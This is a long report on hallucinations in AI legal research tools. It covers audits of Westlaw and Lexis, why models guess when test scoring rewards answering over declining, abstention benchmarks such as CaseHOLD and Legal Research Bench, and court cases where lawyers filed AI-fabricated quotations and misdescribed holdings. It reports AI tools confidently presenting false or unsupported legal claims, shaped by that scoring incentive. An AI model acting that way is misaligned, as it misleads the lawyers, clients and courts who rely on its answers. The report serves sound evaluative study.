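The tool found *Lopez*, the case a lawyer would need. But the opinion explains the old rule before overruling it, and the tool repeated the explanation without the outcome. Looking up *Lopez* in a citator might not reveal the problem, because the overruled case is *Arturo D.* A defense lawyer who trusted the answer might fail to challenge an illegal search. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with a statute when it described a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that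 struck the law down.

If Westlaw's software did leave out citations that KeyCite had flagged, Magesh and colleagues think it may have removed them after the model wrote its answer. One answer, about when a court can decide several related claims together, included an exception with no citation. The wording came from a 2003 Missouri decision that appeared only in the search results below the answer. The state's supreme court had overruled that decision on this point in 2004.

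### Why the correct text may not be enough

Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may depart from a retrieved passage when the passage states a special rule that conflicts with a more general one. The model has probably seen far more text about the general rule during training, and it may follow that text instead.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a similar idea outside law. In one example, a model must identify a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" as either Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The description rules out Einstein, but texts about special relativity mention him so often that a model may choose him anyway, in effect ignoring the word "not".

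One study used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question involved a fact that ruled out one of the two. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of models and reasoning settings. In many of the errors, the model failed to apply relevant facts that it gave correctly when asked about them separately.

Hu and colleagues also derive a formula for when the more common association overrides the less common one, but they assume that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. The experiments did not involve search or legal texts, but the decisive fact was in the prompt, as a retrieved passage would be. "*Arturo D.* is no longer law" is the same kind of fact, a short negation that has to outweigh years of opinions applying the old rule.

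### Why the model guesses

Misreading does not explain why a tool answers when its search has found nothing useful. A better explanation is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, since most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model has found a case that has a 30% chance of being the right authority, and a correct answer earns one point. The expected scores are:

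guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

decline: 0

If a wrong answer scores the same as an admission of ignorance, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. This is still true when the tool runs a search and finds nothing conclusive.

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, since a mistake costs three points. The model with a 30% chance now does better to decline:

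guess: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

A model with an 80% chance of being right should still answer, because its expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer means that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. A test for legal tools could set *t* high, because a wrong citation in a brief is usually worse than an extra search.

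Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. They illustrate the effect in their 2026 paper with two OpenAI models' scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors.

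They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it reduces hallucinations.

Outsiders don't know how legal vendors select and adjust their models, so applying this argument to their products requires some inference. But the same incentive exists in the legal market. When LexisNexis publicized the first version of the audit, it highlighted its rate of accurate answers, a measure that scores a refusal no higher than a false answer. A product can be built to hold back, since Ask Practical Law AI declined the overwhelming majority of the false premise questions. Yet it still hallucinated in nearly half of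 its usable answers, so its frequent refusals did not keep it from answering questions it should have declined.

Incentives also explain the Wilgarten answer, where the tool should have declined to answer, better than the error about *Robers*. In *Robers*, the correct answer was in the opinion, and the model may have had no signal that its answer was a guess.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no internal record of what it does or doesn't know. In their view, better scoring can change how a model phrases its answers but cannot teach it when to decline. They propose an external checker that blocks any claim it cannot confirm in a structured store of facts, and report that their version, the Licensing Oracle, prevented all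 false answers in their tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a penalty gives a model no new information about the law, but their broader claim is hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini and was only slightly less accurate, which suggests that the questions it declined to answer were mostly ones it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues also agree that the first stage of training produces errors regardless of later incentives, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An external checker would be difficult to build for law because someone would first have to turn millions of opinions into a reliable list of holdings, which requires the kind of reading these tools get wrong.

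Other critics doubt that companies would adopt the remedy. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, an excerpt from a report in *Science*, quotes Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield: "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." This prediction is about consumers, but lawyers can face sanctions for a wrong citation, so they have more reason to pay for a tool that sometimes declines to answer, as long as it doesn't do so too often.

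### What models do when the right holding is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models decline to answer when they should. The test uses CaseHOLD, a dataset built from U.S. court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses stating what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes the note, and the model must pick it from five candidates. The other four are real holdings from other citations, chosen for their similar wording.

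Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. He tested six generative models, which write text as ChatGPT does, and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option.

When the correct holding was missing, the generative models often chose a wrong one instead of answering "none". The rate ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. It was 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5. When the correct holding was present, each of these models answered "none" less than 8% of the time.

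In one of these questions, a court cites *In re Bernal* when it declines to introduce a remedy that "in hindsight appears better" for one side. With the real holding removed from the answer choices, the correct answer was "none", which three of the four decision models chose. All six generative models instead chose a holding from another case, about claims and remedies that someone had not pursued in time. That holding contains the word "remedy" and sounds like a reason for refusing one.

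Demir's results also show that a less cautious model can score higher on accuracy. TypeSafe's decision model Jev scored 63.9% on the version with the sixth option, while Perplexity's pplx-decider scored 73.1%. But going by the published rates, pplx-decider chose a wrong holding on about 26% of all the questions and Jev on about 18%. Jev lost points because it answered "none" on 26% of the questions that had a correct holding. Each of those refusals would send a lawyer on an unnecessary search, but a wrong holding can end up in a brief.

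A confidence threshold would help only if a model's confidence falls when it is wrong. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna report its confidence. When no holding was correct but the model picked one anyway, its reported confidence averaged 91%, so an instruction to answer only above 75% would probably have stopped few of these errors. Discarding answers below 90% did reduce the wrong picks, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find a threshold that works.

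The 38% to 86% range comes from models that had no search, so it doesn't estimate how often legal research tools cite the wrong case. The models saw only the passage that cited the case and had to infer what the judge had written, whereas a lawyer could open the opinion and check. Demir also removed the correct holding from 31% of the questions, and nobody knows how often a real search leaves it out. Authority can be missing in other ways, for example because a court has overruled it.

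Most of the models tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper products, and none was a top model of late 2026. They could reply only with the letter of an option, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none. A stronger model using more reasoning might be more reliable at declining to answer. But AbstentionBench, a study of twenty datasets cited by Demir, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining.

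## Have newer tools and models solved the problem?

Newer systems do better legal research than older ones in some tests, but they have not solved the problem. In a study from October 2025, four AI products outscored lawyers who worked without AI. In a stricter test, however, the best model of November 2026 still failed to give a complete, properly sourced answer to 44% of the questions. Neither test covered the main Westlaw and Lexis products. Another test covered their tools for comparing state laws, and both tools got more than a third of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

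### AI products against lawyers

The comparison with lawyers comes from the Vals Legal AI Report (*VLAIR*) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, and to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It later dropped one question because of a wording error. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed questions and model answers meant to reflect everyday private practice. This partly addresses Thomson Reuters's complaint that the questions in the 2024 audit were unlike those customers ask.

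Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) for 40%, and appropriateness (whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client) for 10%. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

On accuracy alone, Counsel Stack scored 81%, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. ChatGPT scored 70% on authoritativeness, below the specialist products' average of 76%.

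An accuracy score of 80% means that answers averaged 2.4 points out of three, not that 80% of them were right. An answer got three points if it was correct with at most minor omissions, two if it reached the right conclusion with small errors or gaps, one if its flaws made it unreliable, and zero if it was wrong or missing. A product could score 80% by getting three points on 80% of the questions and zero on the rest, or by getting three points on 40% and two on 60%. Between about 20% and 60% of its answers could therefore have lost points for flaws. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* takes the scores to mean that roughly one answer in five contains errors, which is the most favorable reading.

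The lawyers came from a US law firm and had experience doing research for clients. They received the same instructions as the AI products, could use any resource except generative AI, and had two weeks to return their answers. LawSites reports that they averaged about 23 minutes per question. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. Their 69% score probably reflects the standard of a competent first attempt more than that of a firm's finished advice.

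The grading also penalized short answers. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The lawyers cited the statute's definition and a single case, without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored between 80% and 100%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers had fewer zeros overall, which suggests they often had the right answer but left out elements the graders wanted.

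Lawyers did better than the AI products when a question depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they mistook it for a real estate question or missed the right provisions.

Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers won by 9 points where they did better. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores, because they would imply an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), three times the gap between those scores.

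Average scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score did not fall. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 14 such questions, and just one was a survey of all 50 states. The study also made jurisdiction easier than it is in practice, because the questions came with instructions such as "Search California primary law", and lawyers often have to work out which jurisdiction's law applies.

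### The products that stayed out

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that they had not opted into the study, and gave no reason. The legal research company vLex entered its assistant, Vincent AI, but withdrew it before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer also reports that at least one major vendor, which it does not name, took part and then didn't want its results made public.

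Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores come only from companies willing to release them and probably make the market as a whole look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. Vendors complain, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* anticipated, that the tests took place in July 2025 but the results were not published until October 16, a long gap for products that change every few weeks.

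*Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a Stanford study by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), tested newer Westlaw and Lexis tools on a narrow task. It covered features that survey the law of all 50 states, which the companies advertise as doing weeks of work in minutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state can deduct a person's food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a reference work by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. The researchers also ran STARA, a statutory research system from Stanford.

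| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing laws it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. It reported that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing provisions on food stamp recovery and child support that give no such power. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. These omissions may be worse for a lawyer, who can catch a false "yes" by reading the cited statute but has no citation to check when a state is missing from the list. The answers from Lexis+ AI also depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. When they asked about three at a time instead of all 50, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions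 rose from 66% to 83%.

Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so they had a stake in the comparison. They also found that the answer key was incomplete. When they checked 181 apparent false "yes" answers from STARA, 135 were right, because the government attorneys had missed the relevant law. Counting those answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools as thoroughly, so the fair comparison is with STARA's original score. A corrected key would also change the grading of some of the commercial tools' answers, in both directions, and could raise or lower their scores by several points.

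Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background to each question. But its customers face the same limit.

Unemployment law is one field, and a 50-state survey is an unusual task. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent public test of how the main successors to the audited products answer ordinary research questions. Those successors are CoCounsel and Deep Research on Westlaw, and Protégé on Lexis. The 2024 figures from Magesh and colleagues are still the best independent ones for these two companies, but both companies have since replaced the software tested.

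The public evidence on Harvey and Vincent AI, two competitors that the audit left out, is not much better. Vals AI tested both in an earlier study, but on tasks such as summarizing documents. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes Harvey's own research benchmark as a set of case law problems that leading models cannot solve even with web search. The benchmark is meant to track the underlying models, so it does not show how often Harvey's product errs.

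In a randomized trial of 127 law students by Schwarcz and colleagues in late 2024, those who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, according to LLRX. That is encouraging, but the trial measured hallucinations in the students' finished work, after any corrections they made, not in the tool's raw answers.

### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the Vals AI study, told Artificial Lawyer that the study had not tested research for court filings, "where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting real filings that contained AI hallucinations, working backwards to prompts that could have produced them, and giving the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models. One prompt was a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should have to pay court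 fees. It included the facts of her finances and a request to cite relevant cases.

Each model was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without a lawyer were most likely to use these models. Together they produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up the citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, checking only that each case existed and that its name matched its number.

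About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.001 that chance alone would produce the difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

These rates are a lower bound on citation errors because they exclude misstated holdings, altered quotations and wrong page numbers. But the prompts all came from filings in which AI had already made errors, so they may be harder than the average request. The rise since 2024 is more informative than the exact rates because every model received the same prompts.

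A rate per citation also understates what a reader of a whole document faces. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document had about 11 citations (8,000 / (8 × 92)). Assuming for simplicity that errors are independent, the chance that a document of that length contains at least one fabricated or mismatched citation is:

at 1.23% per citation: 1 − 0.9877^11 ≈ 13%

at 6.57% per citation: 1 − 0.9343^11 ≈ 53%

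The real gap is probably wider, because newer models put more citations into each document. They also cite less familiar cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, which is typical of landmarks many lawyers would recognize. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the client's facts better, but fewer readers will notice if something about it is wrong, and free databases are less likely to have it.

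The figures do not fit well with the idea that models now invent more because they cite more obscure law. GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases of all, yet an early GPT-4o had the lowest rate of fabrication.

### The models of late 2026

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5.1, and Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers many of them. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 research questions, each of which took about four hours of attorney time. The models work as agents that can search the web and CourtListener, open and store documents, and take up to three hours per question.

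The attorneys also wrote a checklist for each question of what a correct answer must contain, with nine items on average. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item and its cited links lead to the authority it names. An AI grader, GPT-5.4, applies the checklists. On a sample of 45 answers, its pass-or-fail decisions matched those of the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed among themselves.

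Of 13 models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, satisfying every item on 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit for each satisfied item, it scored 85.4%. If every item had the same weight and an independent 85.4% chance of success, only about 23% of its answers would have passed, given an average of 9.4 items per question (0.854^9.4). The actual pass rate is higher because the misses are concentrated in the harder questions. Both scores fairly describe the same answers, so a vendor could advertise the 85.4% while a critic quotes the 42.9%.

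The failures were often serious. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed a central item, such as the main legal conclusion. Another 4.3% satisfied the whole checklist but failed because of a bad source. Search helped a great deal, as Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of the questions without tools. But more searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29.

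Newer models have raised the best score on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) by 12 points in about half a year, from 43.75% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 55.77% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are each one question behind the leader, at 55.29%. All of these scores are from the standings of November 5, 2026, which are apparently based on 208 of the questions.

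A newer model is not always better, however. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.42% of the questions, slightly less than the older GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Sol passed 28.85%, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.08%, a difference of 40 questions that is much too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's greater effort may explain part of the gap, since it used about twice as many tokens and cost more than four times as much per question. If a vendor switches to the latest model to save money, a law firm could therefore get worse research without being told.

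These results are for models with web search and a free case database. A commercial product built on the same model may do better because it also has a citator and a better library, or worse if its vendor limits how long it can search. The standings list only models, so they don't show how a lawyer would score under the same rules.

### Harder places and harder subjects

Hallucination rates also vary widely between jurisdictions, which averages don't show. LLRX summarizes *Place Matters* (2025), in which Damian Curran and colleagues gave models the same legal scenarios set in different locations. The rates were 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and reached 100% for some local statutes, such as an Australian law on residential tenancies. LLRX attributes the pattern to training data, which contains much more material on major jurisdictions than on small ones.

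The 2024 tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the rates. The ordering of jurisdictions is more likely to last, because a new model cannot increase the amount of published law about a small jurisdiction. Web search should narrow the gap where the local law is online, but *Legal Research Bench* cannot show whether it has, because all its questions are about US law.

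Within the United States, results vary widely by subject. In the November standings, the models passed an average of 48.8% of the health law questions but only 15.9% of those on family law, which is mostly state law. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model on family law, passed 10 of the 22 questions.

Vals AI also finds that every model does worse when it has to reconcile several authorities, for example because courts disagree. The average pass rate is 20.7% on those questions and 28.4% overall. On questions about whether a rule is still good law, the average is 27.3%, close to the overall rate. That is better than one might expect from the 2024 audit, in which the tools often relied on overruled cases.

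### Why the figures do not form a trend line

Error rates from different studies can't be compared directly, so the figures of 33% for Westlaw in 2024, 20% for the products in the Vals AI study and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 don't show that errors are disappearing. Even the same model's rate varies between studies. According to LLRX, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions that Dahl and colleagues asked and on 43% of those in the Stanford audit. The gap is wider for GPT-4o, which had a rate of 1.23% in the citation test but was one of the three models behind the rates of 45% to 61% in *Place Matters*. Different questions account for some of this variation, and different definitions of an error account for much of the rest.

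Each method would give a different score to an AI-written memo that reaches the right conclusion and cites ten real cases with the correct names and numbers, but slightly misdescribes the holding of one.

| Method | What it counts | Result for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers with any false statement or misgrounded citation | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations to invented or mismatched cases | 0 errors in 10 |
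| Vals AI, accuracy score | Points out of three | 2 out of 3, or 67% |
| Drozdov and colleagues, pass rate | Answers that satisfy every required item | Fails only if that holding is on the checklist |

The last row also shows that a failure on *Legal Research Bench* is different from a hallucination. An answer that omits a required statute fails even if everything in it is true, while an answer could pass despite a false remark about a case that the checklist doesn't mention. Gemini 4 Carbon's 44% failure rate is therefore not a hallucination rate, and converting it into one would require reading the answers.

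Refusals cause a similar problem. The Stanford audit put them in a separate category, and the Vals AI study generally gave them few points or none. A count of bad citations misses them, because a model that declines to cite anything makes no citation errors. A tool that often refuses could therefore look excellent on a citation count and poor on the other measures.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes replacing these measures with a check of whether the cited authority supports each important legal claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court and on the relevant date. A grader would then catch the misdescribed holding in the memo even if it wasn't on a checklist.

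Grading only the final answer can miss such errors. *LexAgentHallu* examined the intermediate steps of 18 AI agents on legal tasks and found agents that reached the right answer for the wrong reason. But to apply such a standard, someone has to read the authority behind every claim, and the simpler checklist already took four hours of attorney time per question.

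## What do court records show about errors that lawyers missed?

Lawyers have filed false citations produced by ChatGPT, Westlaw's AI assistant and other tools. Some had not checked the citations, and others had checked them badly. Court records do not show how common this is, because they include an error only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against the airline in which a federal judge in New York ruled in June 2023. The plaintiff's lawyers had trouble finding federal precedent through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of the lawyers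 and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### What gets into the database

This account of *Mata* comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public record of such rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing while teaching how little data there was on hallucinations in law. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

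A case qualifies for Charlotin's database if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some rulings in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags rulings. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

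Each entry is one ruling, which may cover several bad citations and may not impose a sanction. Many entries record only a warning. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

The database had 2,203 entries when Demir consulted it on October 19, 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The share among all errors in court filings is probably higher, because misdescribed cases are harder to spot than invented ones.

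### Is the number rising or falling?

The total keeps growing, and 1,264 of the 2,203 entries in October dated from 2026. But the number of new rulings per quarter has stopped growing. In mid-2026 Charlotin told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the list had seemed to grow exponentially until the previous fall and had since leveled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Robert reports Charlotin's later figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200.

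Some of this decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. His counts for the first two quarters are already above the plateau he described in the middle of the year. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) gave a total of 719 in January, but about 940 of the current entries date from before 2026. Most of the difference must be older rulings he found later. The third-quarter count could still reach the second's, but the fourth is much further behind.

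Rulings also come months after the filings they concern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes sanctions that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed in November 2026 over a brief from 2025. Rulings from 2026 therefore partly reflect lawyers' tools and habits from 2025.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He may be right, particularly since lawyers seem to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while rulings level off, the number of caught errors per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. But it would also have fallen if models had moved from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones, which fewer readers notice.

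### Who makes the errors, and with which tools

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 American entries in the database's October 2026 download and counted 885 that involve people representing themselves and 587 that involve lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for a Stanford law center, says this is likely because most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025).

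The British pattern is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his first 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these percentages describe his collection and do not show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each files.

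The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October. These are the entries that bear on whether trained people catch the errors, but they contain little information about the tools.

| Tool recorded in the 587 US entries involving lawyers | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI use implied, no tool named | 321 |
| Unidentified | 145 |
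| At least one tool named | 117 |
| ...ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| ...a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis | roughly 30 to 40 |
| ...Claude | 14 |
| ...Copilot | 6 |
| ...Gemini | 5 |
| ...Perplexity | 3 |

In about four out of five entries, the database doesn't show which tool the lawyer used. Among the rest, general chatbots are the most common, which is consistent with AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) and NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. The bar association lists Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel as less frequent sources.

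Products sold to lawyers still account for between a quarter and a third of the entries that name a tool, but they may not have caused that share of the errors. Courts often learn which tool a lawyer used only if the lawyer tells them, and admitting to using Westlaw sounds better than admitting to using ChatGPT. Matuszak's *AI Hallucination* describes a lawyer who was horrified by the mistakes in a complaint because the team had used Lexis products. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the Fifth Circuit did not determine which source produced the errors.

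### A brief written with Westlaw's CoCounsel

The tool is known in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case in Kentucky, and the trial judge had increased his offense level for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase. Howe had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025.

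Howe had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file and filed the result. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

The appeals judges became suspicious as soon as they saw the name of the first file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the briefs, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. Howe attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to the court's own decisions in *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere, found none, and concluded that Howe had not simply mixed up his citations.

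The descriptions of the two cases were also wrong. Howe's brief cited *Washington* as a case in which the court had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. According to the brief, there was no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed anyone, but he had conceded that he did. The court threw out the increase in *Anthony* because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved.

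On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to produce every authority he had cited and explain how he had written and checked the briefs. He promptly admitted everything. On April 3, the court denied him any pay for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. It also removed him from the case, so Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

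Howe spent six hours editing, but if that was a check, it was a poor one, because he evidently did not compare the quotations with the opinions. The court also faulted him for leaving supervision of the AI's work to staff. Everything he cited was real, so confirming in a database that the sources existed would not have revealed the errors. The judges found the errors themselves, and their opinion mentions no objection from the prosecution. Their first clue was the file's name, which a lawyer could have changed.

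A second case involving Westlaw, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, followed in October in a federal court in New York. According to Demir, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir does not report who noticed the problem or what the court did about it.

Thomson Reuters argued in 2024 that inaccuracies carry little risk when lawyers read the primary sources. In both cases, people relied on the company's tools and did not read the sources closely enough, or at all. Two cases are too few to show how common this is among Westlaw users.

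### A federal prosecutor's office

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, the plaintiff found the errors in a government lawyer's brief. Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change to the military health program's medication coverage, and he asked the court to add documents to the record. Rudy Renfer, an assistant U.S. attorney with 30 years' experience, opposed the request in a brief filed on December 23, 2025. Fivehouse replied that the brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases.

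Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers checked and agreed. Renfer had cited three real Fourth Circuit decisions, but he attributed phrases to one of them, such as "mere allegations," that do not appear in it. He also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. At a hearing in March 2026 he read out a statement accepting responsibility, again without mentioning AI. He admitted using AI only when the judge went through the fabrications one by one. He said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft on December 22, panicked, used AI to catch up and never verified the quotations. Judge Numbers did not believe him, partly because the brief was not due until December 30.

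Numbers noted that the legal positions in Renfer's filings were valid. An expert checking the brief's conclusions might therefore have noticed nothing wrong. Only someone who opened the cited cases would have found that they did not contain what Renfer claimed.

The Justice Department reportedly fired Renfer the day after the hearing. Numbers took the firing into account and limited the court's sanction to a public reprimand. The department's office for professional misconduct later published a finding that an unnamed prosecutor, whose conduct matches Renfer's, had knowingly violated his duty of candor, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

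In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

### A firm that had a policy and a cite-check

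Howe seems to have had little guidance on using AI, but Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington law firm that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. He still signed the brief at issue in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

Rollo was leading the firm's test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product, and used it to draft and shorten arguments. He asked a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations. According to Brinsa, he then filed the brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations himself. In January 2026, opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

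Rollo filed a corrected version the next day. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, even though he knew exactly which passages were suspect, and his opponents had to write to the court again. The assigned check and the signing lawyer had already missed these errors.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm because of its safeguards. She saw no point in sending him to an AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and helped lead the firm's training. Rollo's side had won the fee dispute in February, so, as in *Fivehouse*, the false citations did not mean that the party was wrong about the law.

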